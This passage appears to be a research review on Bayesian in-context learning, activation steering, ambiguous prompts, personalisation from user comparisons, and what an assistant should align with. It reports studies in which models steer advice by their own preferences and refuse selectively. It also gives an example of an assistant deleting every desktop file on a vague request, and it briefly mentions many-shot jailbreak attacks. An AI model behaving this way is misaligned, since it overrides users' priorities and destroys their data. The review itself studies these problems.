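A Bayesian learner that treats the order of its examples as irrelevant must satisfy the *martingale property*: its prediction should not change, on average, if it first simulates more data from its own predictions and then conditions on them. For example, if a coin of unknown bias has come up heads three times in four flips, a uniform prior gives a probability of 4/6 that the next flip is heads. Simulating one more flip gives heads with probability 2/3, which would raise the prediction to 5/7, and tails with probability 1/3, which would lower it to 4/7. The average is still 4/6 because simulated flips contain no new information.

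Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property on three synthetic tasks with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models satisfied it over short runs of generated data, but their predictions drifted over longer runs. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data at the rate a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in large language models is not Bayesian. They illustrate the risk with a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the rest. The forecast could then depend on which missing patient the model fills in first.

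I think this result refutes less than it seems to. The test applies to learners that treat the examples as interchangeable, but order matters in almost every document a language model trains on, so a perfect Bayesian learner of such documents could fail it. Xie and colleagues' networks were also sensitive to the order of examples. The test does rule out the convenient version of the theory, in which a prompt of labelled examples works like HyRe's adaptation set and any order gives the same weights.

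Later coin-flip experiments gave consistent results for the direction of the update but more varied results for its size. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) compares models' predictions for a biased coin with those of Bayes' rule and finds partial support, but explicitly does not claim that the models are Bayesian internally. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 100 flips of coins whose chance of heads was 25%, 50% or 75%. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and those of larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1. For comparison, a Bayesian with a uniform prior who had seen 75 heads in 100 flips would predict heads with probability 0.745.

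Models follow Bayes' rule much more closely when they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models an explicit prior and a description of how the evidence arises, then compared their stated probabilities with the exact answer. Without reasoning, the models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities and remained consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When the calculation had no exact solution, models that could run code approximated the answer closely.

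This doesn't restore support for the theory of Xie and colleagues, which is about what a model does implicitly as it predicts the next word. A model that writes out Bayes' rule is doing arithmetic that a program could do for it. But the explicit calculation may be more useful to a user with an ambiguous request, because it produces probabilities that someone can inspect.

### How examples and steering shift apparent beliefs

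Developers can also change a model's behaviour through *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. This vector is usually the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that show some trait and its average on prompts that don't. Like reweighting, activation steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fit both kinds of control into one equation. They consider a concept, such as answering like a narcissist, and its absence. After N examples and steering of strength m, the log-odds of the concept are

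log-odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α).

Here b is the model's starting belief, a and γ measure the effects of steering and of examples, and α discounts later examples. Steering changes the prior, and examples add evidence. The evidence term begins as a count of the labels that contradict a concept, the same as HyRe's 0–1 error. With α = 0, this term would grow in proportion to the number of examples, as HyRe's does. Bigelow and colleagues need the discount because language models gain less from each additional example.

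Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The equation then gives the concept these probabilities:

| Steering term a × m | No examples | 4 examples | 16 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 88% |
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 98% |
| +2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 99.8% |

Without steering, the concept reaches a probability of 50% after 16 examples. Steering toward the concept reduces this to 4 examples, and steering equally strongly away from it raises it to 36. With α = 0, an unsteered model would need only 4. The probability changes abruptly, so a model can seem unaffected by the first few examples and then switch.

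The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and prompts held up to 128 examples. The equation's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The equation also predicted the number of examples at which the model adopted the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues found similar results with two other models of seven to nine billion parameters and on a task with permuted sentiment labels.

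A four-parameter curve that fits averages this well is useful for forecasting, particularly for attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of harmful behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model computes Bayes' rule. Bigelow and colleagues report that steering had no clear effect on some models, that it typically works in only one or a few layers, and that the pattern fails for very large steering vectors. They also study only one concept and its absence, whereas an ambiguous request can have many readings. Steering one concept can change others. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed the anger it inferred in a story.

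### Early experiments with planted ambiguity

Two studies adapted the planted-shortcut design from image classifiers to prompts. The models they tested are several generations behind current ones, so the studies are now useful mainly for their method.

AmbiBench, a benchmark by Tamkin and colleagues, has six simple tasks in three pairs. In each pair, the sentences contain two features, such as the subject and the location, either of which could determine the label. In the first experiment, people and models saw two labelled examples that fitted both features, then had to label a third sentence on which the features disagreed. When the instruction named the feature, people made no errors on five of the six tasks, and the two best models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and 003, came close. Most other models did poorly, including one with 175 billion parameters that was not trained on human feedback.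 When the feature was blanked out of the instruction, people and the better models scored about 50%, as they should, except on the negation task, where people guessed the intended rule every time, evidently because they have defaults of their own.

The second experiment kept the instruction blank and increased the number of examples to 20. The first example leaves only one version of each of the two candidate rules possible, and each later example has an even chance of distinguishing between them. An ideal learner would therefore have a 94% chance of knowing the rule after five examples. All the models did much worse than this. Text-davinci-002 still beat the 96 human participants, though some participants may have been tired or distracted by the end.

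The ability to handle ambiguity turned out to be teachable. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned the plain 175-billion-parameter model on 272 prompts from four of the tasks, and it matched text-davinci-002 on the other two. Fine-tuning on similar prompts with only one varying feature brought no improvement, so the training prompts had to include both ambiguity and its resolution. However, all six tasks use similar templates, and each has only two possible rules.

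*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on natural text, using prompts whose labels fit two rules. For example, a prompt might label positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the labels could depend on either sentiment or topic. Each prompt had 16 examples. The model's labels on 1,200 test items, for which the two rules gave different answers, showed which rule it had followed. Two versions of GPT-3 were much more likely to label by sentiment than by features such as length or punctuation.

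Training changed these defaults. When either the logical relation between two sentences or their genre (government report or fiction) could explain the examples, the original GPT-3 followed genre 88% of the time. Given the same prompt, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, followed it 29% of the time.

Si and colleagues then tried to move the models towards a chosen rule. The table gives the percentage of test items on which each model followed that rule, averaged over tasks. The "standard" rule uses the label the dataset was made for, and the "alternative" rule uses the competing feature.

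| Prompt | GPT-3, standard | text-davinci-002, standard | GPT-3, alternative | text-davinci-002, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Meaningful label words | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanation after each example | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Eight examples that separate the rules | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

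The columns for the standard rule leave out sentiment, which the models already followed almost perfectly.

The last row is the most useful for comparison with reweighting. In HyRe at its default temperature, eight examples that one head gets right and another gets wrong multiply the first head's relative weight by about 3,000. After eight such examples, text-davinci-002 followed the intended alternative rule on barely half of the items. Either it started with a very strong preference for the other rule or it made poor use of the labels. For the genre rule, replacing 0 and 1 with meaningful words raised the figure from 29% to 96%, whereas the eight examples raised it to 66%. For word overlap between the sentences, which is harder to suggest through a label, meaningful words lowered the figure slightly.

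### Noticing an ambiguity and acting on it

A model that picks the wrong rule may have failed to detect that two rules were possible, or it may have detected both and defaulted to the one it was biased towards. The main experiments in Tamkin et al. and Si et al. can't separate these failures, because the model could only answer with a label, not comment on the prompt or ask about it.

Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 and 003 20 labelled examples, then asked them to name the withheld category and sorted the replies by hand. The models sometimes succeeded, especially with religious leaders and proper nouns, but mostly failed on the other four tasks, even though they labelled the sentences well. A model can therefore act on the right reading without being able to state it, so its failure to mention an ambiguity is poor evidence of how it will behave. Testing the reverse case, in which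 a model mentions both readings and then follows the wrong one, would require recording the model's comments alongside its choice.

Another experiment used a small coding task in which the model wrote commands to create storage buckets on Amazon's cloud service. The prompt included two examples. In both, the user happened to have a Japanese name and the bucket happened to be in Japan. The model then had to create a bucket for a user with a name like Margaret Richards. It could keep the Japanese region, assuming the company stores its data in Japan, or choose a different region to match the name.

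Text-davinci-002 sometimes did one and sometimes the other. It moved the bucket far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one more example with a name of the same national origin almost eliminated the problem. Both versions of the command run without an error, and people may not notice the region in a long command. Both would also pass an automatic test that checks only whether a bucket exists.

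### Choosing an informative question

A model that keeps explicit probabilities for several readings can calculate which question would help most. The standard measure is *expected information gain*, which Filbry and colleagues write as the expected drop in entropy. If θ is the user's intention, q a question and y the answer, then

EIG(q) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | q, y)].

This is the same quantity as HyRe's BALD score, with readings in place of heads.

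Suppose a user asks an assistant to "clean up" a table of customers. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.4 to correcting spelling, 0.3 to deleting duplicate rows, 0.2 to deleting incomplete rows and 0.1 to deleting unused columns. This distribution has an entropy of 1.85 bits.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Should I delete any rows? | 0.5 | 1.00 bit |
| Are duplicates the problem? | 0.3 | 0.88 bits |
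| Should I delete unused columns? | 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
| Is the table about customers? | 1.0 | 0 bits |

The question about rows is best because it splits the probability evenly. But the measure doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be, so it ranks the question about columns low even if deleting a column would be disastrous.

Filbry and colleagues tested this loop of asking and updating with the game 20 Questions. One player thinks of an animal and the model asks yes-or-no questions such as "Does it swim?". The set of possible animals is open-ended, so the model keeps a shortlist with probabilities and revises which animals are on it after each answer. This is not strict Bayesian updating, but it lets the model add a hypothesis it had overlooked, which HyRe can't do because its set of heads is fixed.

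In their second environment, ProteinWorld, the model must identify fictional proteins by choosing experiments. Because the researchers know every probability, they can measure how much worse the model's choices are than those of a perfect Bayesian player. They also compare the two players' beliefs using a KL divergence that heavily penalizes dropping a possibility too early. If the evidence supports two possibilities at 0.7 and 0.3 and the model gives the second a probability of one in a million, the penalty is 3.5. If the evidence has settled on one possibility and the model still gives the other 0.3, the penalty is only 0.36. This measure also makes sense for ambiguous requests, since a model that has discarded the user's intended reading has no reason to ask about it.

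Stated probabilities are useful here only if they are coherent. Filbry and colleagues test this by asking models for the probabilities of future events, both within one chat and in separate chats, and looking for *Dutch books*, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts the model's probabilities as fair prices. For example, if a model gives two mutually exclusive readings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a bettor who trusts it would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns at most 1.

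They note that earlier systems assume models update badly, and compensate with fine-tuning or an external program that enforces Bayes' rule. Their results suggest that models with reasoning and code may no longer need this help. Good performance in 20 Questions is evidence that a model can act well on an uncertainty it knows about, but little evidence that it would notice one in real use. A player of the game already knows that something is hidden and that the point is to ask questions, whereas an assistant told to clean up a table has to suspect a second reading before it can give that reading a probability.

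### Advice that follows the model's own preferences

Some requests, such as "Which of these two should I donate to?", are ambiguous because the answer depends on values the user hasn't mentioned. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models from two unnamed companies and found that the model's own preferences often settled the choice.

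They first asked each model which entity it preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs of 72 entities, and used the answers to rank the entities. In separate queries, they asked for advice without telling the model to use its preferences. They also presented reading-comprehension questions from the BoolQ benchmark as a competition in which correct answers would earn money for a named entity. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five models, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

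| What they compared with the preference ranking | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's direct ranking of 36 entities | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advice on which of two entities to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusals to advise, more frequent for less preferred entities | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on BoolQ | −0.24 to 0.64 |

The models' advice matched their preferences about as closely as two ways of measuring those preferences matched each other. This is less surprising than it sounds, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are similar questions when the user reveals nothing else. It is still a problem for users who want advice based on their own priorities, because they would get a recommendation shaped by the model's training, with no sign that their question could be read another way. The Institute's revised abstract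 describes the simulated users as having priorities that either match or oppose the model's preferences, and Slama and colleagues report that all five models gave advice in line with their own preferences.

The prompt told the models that the choice was subjective, to discourage refusals, and this may have encouraged them to answer according to their own preferences. When the researchers removed the wording that forced an answer, the models often refused and said that the decision was personal. Yet three of them gave this reason in 96–99% of refusals about the entities they liked most and only 51–61% of refusals about those they liked least. A model can evidently recognize that a choice belongs to the user and still let its preferences affect when it says so. The researchers sorted refusals into six categories, none of which covered asking the user a question, so the study doesn't show how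 often the models would have asked one.

The quality of the models' work varied little with their preferences. Two models answered BoolQ questions more accurately for entities they preferred, but by less than one percentage point, and one model showed the opposite pattern on the validation questions. Slama and colleagues found no effect on harder tasks that required using tools, though they tested only ten entities per model and warn that they could have missed a small effect. They also kept reasoning to a minimum, so the results apply more to quick answers than to deliberate ones. The whole study is correlational, so a common cause in the training data could produce both the preferences and the advice.

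Newer studies differ on whether models' preferences affect their behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, in four areas such as policy and religion. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices on average, but the study reports a gap between these preferences and what the models do when a preferred outcome is at stake. *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, found that the number of attempts models made at a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. The Institute's researchers instead scored whether the model solved the task. Extra attempts don't necessarily change whether a model succeeds, so both results could be right.

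A user can try to override a model's default by stating a preference or by giving examples. *Right vs. Right* (2024) compared the two methods on ethical dilemmas where each option is backed by a good value. When the prompt stated which value should win, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 83.1% of cases. When the prompt conveyed the preference only through examples, it complied in 13.6% of cases with one example and 44.1% with more. GPT-4o complied in 71.0% of cases with a stated preference and about 39% with examples. Increasing the number of examples from five to ten did not reliably improve the results.

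The models clearly could act on the preference once they knew it, so much of the shortfall must come from inferring it. Several values may explain the same choice. These models are now old, and reasoning might narrow the gap. But HyRe also learns only from examples, so it cannot use a plain statement of what the user wants unless someone first turns it into labelled comparisons.

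## Evidence from real users' preferences

A few comparisons can reveal what someone wants only if that person would choose similarly next time. Synthetic users are consistent because researchers build them that way. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used language models to help write 1,500 personas and found that many were too vague to settle a choice. A persona whose description left out diet might prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. The researchers added details until the labels became consistent, which cut the average entropy of a label from 0.64 to 0.13 (in natural-log units). This is roughly equivalent to going from choosing the same answer 66% of the time to choosing it 97% of the time.

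Short descriptions of real people are a poor substitute for their choices. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) found that language models given such descriptions agreed poorly with the people described.

Repeated votes from the same people can distinguish lasting differences between people from inconsistency within each person, but pooled, anonymous votes cannot. If 60% of votes favour longer answers because 60% of people always prefer them and the rest never do, two votes by the same person always agree. If everyone picks the longer answer 60% of the time, two votes by the same person agree only 52% of the time, and there are no differences between people to learn. Real users probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

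### Votes on Arena

Arena is a public website where anonymous volunteers enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and then vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 115,000 of these votes, from mid-2024 and mid-2025, to estimate how much users' tastes differ.

Their statistical model gives each answer a value based on its accuracy (as scored by a language model), 13 features of style and the model that wrote it. The weights on these features vary between users by an amount estimated from the votes. For example, a user with average tastes picks an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, but an estimated 42% of users prefer the answer without the table.

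Fradkin and colleagues then drew simulated users from this distribution and tested several ways of choosing an answer for them. The baseline was a single answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model for the average user. No person compared the answers, so the win rates are the fitted model's predictions of how often a simulated user would prefer the chosen answer to the baseline.

| How the answer is chosen | Knowledge of the user | Predicted win rate |
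|---|---|---|
| Best of ten models' answers | None | 54% |
| Best of ten models' answers | All tastes | 65% |
| Best of ten Gemini answers | None | 56% |
| Best of ten Gemini answers | All tastes | 61% |
| One Gemini answer, with tastes stated in the prompt | Up to four strong tastes | 68% |

Knowing the user adds five points in the two rows with ten Gemini answers, which are the closest to best-of-N with a reweighted reward model. Stating the user's tastes in the prompt does better while generating only one answer, but 42% of its gain comes from web links, which the fitted model rewards whether or not they work. If links added nothing to the score, prompting would win 61% of the time and choosing among the ten models' answers would win 64%.

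The 65% also assumes perfect knowledge of the user. In a simulation where the system had to learn each user's tastes from votes, 10 comparisons closed 29% of the gap between knowing nothing about the user and knowing everything. Forty comparisons closed 58% and gave a win rate of 60%. These results are still optimistic, because the simulated users never change their tastes and the system starts out knowing how tastes are distributed in the population.

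The more serious problem is that the estimation treats every vote as if it came from a different person. It therefore cannot distinguish a population in which 42% of people dislike tables from one in which people dislike tables on 42% of occasions, as Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge. To the extent that each person's preferences vary between occasions, their figures overstate what a system could gain by learning about its users.

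In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Garbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used repeated votes from 115 active Arena users to rank the models separately for each user. They then compared each user's ranking with the overall one. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation near zero or below. With Elo ratings, which update after every vote, the average was 0.43.

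The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 suggests that much of the apparent disagreement is estimation noise. Someone who votes 50 times among 50 models sees each model only twice on average, so their ranking would look erratic even if everyone had the same tastes. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

### Ratings from the same person

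*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records disagreement among real users. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, surveyed their preferences and had them talk to 21 language models. They asked each person to hold six conversations, including two about personal values and two about controversial subjects. Participants rated the answers immediately, using a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100.

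In the survey, participants largely agreed that a model's answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. But these survey ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons the same people later gave for preferring particular answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the link. They also note that the slider adds noise to each person's ratings.

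PRISM cannot show how much of the disagreement is stable. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom rated the same answers, and the whole task took only 70 minutes on average. Asking people to rate the same answers again a few weeks later would measure the noise directly.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) provides a better test of whether a person's examples carry information specific to that person. It uses some of an annotator's judgements to predict their other judgements. In the best configuration, eight examples with the annotator's reasons raised a language model's accuracy by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. Examples from a different annotator helped far less, so at least part of the gain came from information specific to the annotator.

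The gains were smaller when averaged over all models and numbers of examples. Judgements alone raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.9% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 50.1% on helpfulness. Adding reasons raised it further, to 50.5% on harmlessness and 53.7% on helpfulness.

People were consistent across the two tasks mainly in how often they answered "neutral" (correlation 0.73). How predictable a person was on one task was only weakly correlated with how predictable they were on the other (0.18). Some of what a model learns from a person's examples may therefore be how that person uses the scale. HyRe couldn't benefit from this because its comparisons have no neutral option.

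### Do people prefer personalised answers?

FSPO, or few-shot preference optimisation, trains a language model to use a person's earlier choices when it answers that person's next question. The training data come from synthetic users, but Singh and colleagues also tested the trained model on 50 people recruited online. Participants first labelled some comparisons. Then, on new questions, they chose between an answer personalised from those labels and an ordinary one. The study used 11 questions. Participants preferred the personalised answer 68.2% of the time over one from the original model and 72.3% of the time over one from a conventionally fine-tuned model.

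These choices come from the people whose tastes the model was meant to match, which makes them more relevant than most evidence in this field. However, the study lacked the most informative control, a model trained on the same preferences but given no examples from the user. The tests on synthetic users suggest that this omission matters. In those tests, what appears to be such a model beat the original model 72.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for FSPO trained with the same objective. About two thirds of the gain over 50% therefore required no knowledge of the user.

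The human result could therefore reflect better answers in general. Showing each participant some answers personalised for somebody else would have helped to test this.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, obtained a less favourable result from real chat logs. They had language models infer facts about users from past conversations, then write answers using the relevant ones. Three annotators compared these answers with generic ones and judged 54.6% of the personalised answers no better. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but their average ratings were only slightly above neutral.

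The annotators were not the users, so their ratings don't show whether the users would have liked the answers. Their ratings also correlated only weakly with one another (0.33). The study is stronger evidence about simulated judges, because all five language models that rated the same answers scored the personalised ones higher than the annotators did. The win rates that simulated judges gave user-vector methods may be similarly inflated.

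Zhang and colleagues also show how inference from a few examples goes wrong. Overgeneralisation was the most common reason annotators doubted an inferred fact, accounting for 53.9% of such cases. For example, one model inferred from a single translation request that the user was learning French. The models also applied these facts too widely, selecting 40–60% of them as relevant to a new prompt, while each annotator selected about 20%. HyRe could make a similar error because it applies one set of weights to everything the user asks.

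### Descriptions and records of behaviour

A written description of a user's tastes might carry more information than comparisons. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared free-form text profiles of users' tastes with collaborative filtering, which uses records of the items users have interacted with to predict a person's tastes from those of people with similar histories. Text predicted preferences substantially better when a user's history was short and remained competitive as the history grew. Combining the two gave the best predictions.

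*Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025) found that a user's reviews of specific items helped language models predict that user's other ratings more than a general description of the user's preferences did. On one dataset, adding reviews reduced the error of OpenAI's o3 by 13%. But *How Much Do Reviews Really Contribute?* (da Silva, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found that review text added little to a strong collaborative-filtering system.

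These findings are compatible if text matters most when little else is known about the user, as when someone has supplied only five comparisons. Asking that person for a sentence of explanation is therefore probably more useful than asking for a sixth comparison. The work by da Silva and colleagues and the work on off-the-shelf models both predict ratings, which mix a person's taste with their habit of scoring high or low.

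### Preferences that change

People rarely say that their tastes have changed. When their choices shift, a system has to infer whether the cause is a lasting change in taste, a new kind of task or noise.

*WASP* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It reports that product reviews or research abstracts by the same person are less alike the further apart in time they were written. This is evidence that people's writing changes, but not necessarily that their tastes do. For example, a new parent who starts reviewing prams will write differently even if their tastes stay the same.

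The more controlled test in *WASP* uses synthetic users built from film ratings. Each user starts out liking or disliking each of four genres. Later ratings of two new films in a genre either confirm or reverse that taste, and genres without new ratings should keep their old status. The user never states the change, so the system has to infer it. However, the test is built so that two ratings are always enough to signal a complete reversal, whereas a real horror fan who gives two horror films low ratings may just have seen two bad films.

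Chat feedback is just as hard to interpret. *UPSHIFT* (2026) condenses a user's follow-up messages into a single vector that steers the model. Among its limitations, *UPSHIFT* notes that a later message may add a requirement for the current task rather than reveal a lasting preference, and that preferences may differ between tasks or sessions. A single vector cannot switch between conflicting preferences depending on the task.

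Some models have trouble even with changes that users state outright. In *When Context Changes* (2026), users gave an updated preference, and a later message mentioned the old one as out of date. GPT-4o never returned the old preference, but a Qwen model did so 14.8% of the time, rising to 36.7% when that later message appeared closer to the final question.

HyRe does not account for changes in a user's taste, because it adds up errors over the whole adaptation set. Suppose one head fits the user's old taste, another fits the new one, and the user has given 20 labels that favour the old head. The two heads would return to equal weight only after 20 contrary labels. If each new label reduced the earlier totals by 10%, six would be enough, but the weights would also respond more to a passing mood.

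### What one to five comparisons can reveal

If we assume that differences in taste are stable, we can use the Arena estimates to calculate roughly how well choices between answers identify a user's taste. We compare two users, one whose liking for some feature is a standard deviation above average and one whose liking is a standard deviation below. Each repeatedly chooses between two answers that differ only in that feature. When the feature is length, the answers differ by one standard deviation. The last three columns give the chance of correctly identifying which user made the choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

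| Feature | How often each user picks the answer with more of it | 1 comparison | 5 comparisons | 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 81% and 17% | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| Tables | 72% and 35% | 68% | 81% | 89% |
| Length | 67% and 52% | 57% | 62% | 68% |

The 72% for tables happens to be close to the 73% agreement implied by HyRe's default temperature. Five comparisons are enough to detect a strong taste for links, but they show little about length because both users usually prefer the longer answer.

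Ordinary comparisons would do worse, since the answers differ in many ways at once and the most revealing features are rare. Only 4% of the answers in the Arena data contain a link and 6% a table. If these features occur independently in the two answers, there is a 67% chance that none of five random comparisons pairs an answer that has a link with one that doesn't. For tables, the chance is 55%. A developer who wants to learn about these preferences therefore has to choose the questions deliberately.

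One to five comparisons can therefore be enough to detect one strong preference, if the questions are designed to expose it and the answer is used soon afterwards for similar requests, but they are too few for a general profile of what a person wants. Even ten comparisons closed less than a third of the gap in a simulation where tastes didn't change, and the human studies haven't shown that real people's preferences are easier to infer.

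These outcomes are also all immediate choices, ratings or judgements. None of the studies tested whether the answers people preferred served them better later, for example whether a student who chose the simpler explanation went on to understand the subject.

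## Which behaviour is correct when instructions are ambiguous

A record of someone's past choices does not by itself determine how an assistant should handle that person's next request. More data would reduce the part of the problem caused by small samples and noisy labels. The rest would remain even with a perfect record, because any finite set of observations fits multiple rules that give different answers in new cases.

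### The grue problem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form in the mid-twentieth century. An object is *grue* if somebody observes it before a future date t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue." But the first rule predicts that an emerald first observed after t will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

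Which rule looks simple depends on the language a learner starts with. "Grue" looks contrived to an English speaker because its definition mentions a date. But suppose a language has "grue" and also *bleen*, for objects that are blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. Someone who grew up with these two words would need a date to define "green", as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise. Goodman's answer was to favour words that people have long used to make predictions, and "green" has a much longer history than "grue".

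Lee and colleagues start from a similar premise, that any finite set of instructions or examples leaves a task incompletely specified. Suppose a user could answer 20 yes-or-no questions about their tastes and has answered five. There are 2^15 = 32,768 ways to complete the list, and for any unanswered question, exactly half of them contain a "yes". A learner that gave every completion equal weight would therefore put the chance of a "yes" at 50% for each remaining question, however many answers it received. HyRe can learn from five labels because training has already narrowed the possibilities to 100 rules before the user labels anything.

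Rival rules about a person's tastes need not be contrived. Someone who keeps picking short answers may want brevity everywhere or only on some subjects, and many people fit each description. Unlike someone studying emeralds, an assistant can ask which rule is right. But it needs a standard of correctness to decide which differences are worth asking about and what to do when asking is impractical.

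### Six standards for one request

OpenAI (2025) gave an example in an earlier edition of its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. A user says "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files. Suppose the user is an office worker whose desktop holds 150 screenshots, a folder she shares with a colleague, and the only copies of last year's tax receipts, which she has forgotten about. She usually deletes screenshots after a week.

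*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists the main proposals for what an AI system should align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. The table applies them to the office worker's request, using shared norms in place of values.

| Standard | What the assistant might do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Literal words | Anything that clears the desktop, including deleting every file | The words allow outcomes she would hate |
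| Intention | Sort the files into folders | She has no intention about files she has forgotten |
| Revealed preference | Delete the old screenshots, as she usually does | Her habits may reflect haste, and they don't cover receipts |
| Informed preference | Store the receipts safely, as she would want if she remembered them | The assistant has to guess a choice she has never made |
| Interests | Back everything up, and keep the receipts even if she asks to delete them | The assistant's judgement replaces hers |
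| Shared norms | Leave the shared folder alone until the colleague agrees | Norms vary between workplaces |

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a relatively clear consensus among technical researchers against extremely literal obedience. Even taken literally, the office worker's instruction doesn't specify one action, since either deleting the files or moving them all into one folder could clear the desktop.

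Her intention is a better guide, but Gabriel points out that working it out may also require a good understanding of her preferences and values. Intentions can be faulty or absent. Gabriel argues that an agent must be able to decide sensibly in unforeseen situations where it has neither clear instructions nor a well-formed intention to follow. The tax receipts are a small example.

HyRe's labels record revealed preferences. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) summarises Gabriel's objections to such preferences. People prefer some things that harm them, they have preferences about how other people should behave, and they adapt their preferences to their circumstances. For instance, someone who has used a rambling chatbot for years might always pick the shortest answer, even when a longer answer from a better model would help more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*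 similarly notes that a person can click on a link without benefiting from it.

Informed preferences and interests correct for such mistakes, but nobody can observe either directly. The further the assistant goes beyond what the user has said or done, the more it can get wrong. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) still argues for going beyond instructions, intentions and preferences, because all three can be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

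Gabriel favours values as the goal. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining them as the criteria people use when they choose something for its own sake. Such a value can be quite specific. If the office worker cares about finding things without having to think, a few well-named folders serve her better than an elaborate archive.

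### Preferences as evidence of something else

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against making preferences the target of alignment, because people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. On their view, a person's choice is evidence about those values, norms and reasons and can stand in for them, but satisfying the choice is not the goal.

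The same label can express two different judgements. "This is a good summary" judges an answer as an example of its kind, whereas "I want this one" takes everything into account. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this distinction to the annotators who supply training comparisons. On this view, an annotator's label records a judgement that an answer meets certain criteria in a certain context, and is only weak evidence of what the eventual users want.

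Suppose a primary-school teacher labels five pairs of explanations according to which would better suit a ten-year-old. HyRe would then favour simple language even when she asks about her own pension. Her labels were accurate, but the system would have mistaken her judgement about what suits children for her own preference. Asking her what she had in mind while labelling would be a simple fix.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems not with preferences but with standards that fit a system's social role and that the people affected have agreed on. A general-purpose assistant would then have to act as a good assistant does, which includes not reorganising a colleague's files without permission. Such standards are more useful for ruling actions out than for settling matters of taste. For example, no professional norm determines whether the office worker's folders should be sorted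 by month or by project.

For a request like hers, intention seems the best starting point. The assistant's guess that she would want to keep the receipts if she remembered them is a good reason to tell her about them, but a weaker reason to act without telling her. The colleague's folder is a separate matter, because her wishes don't give the assistant permission to move someone else's files.

### An instruction as evidence about the goal

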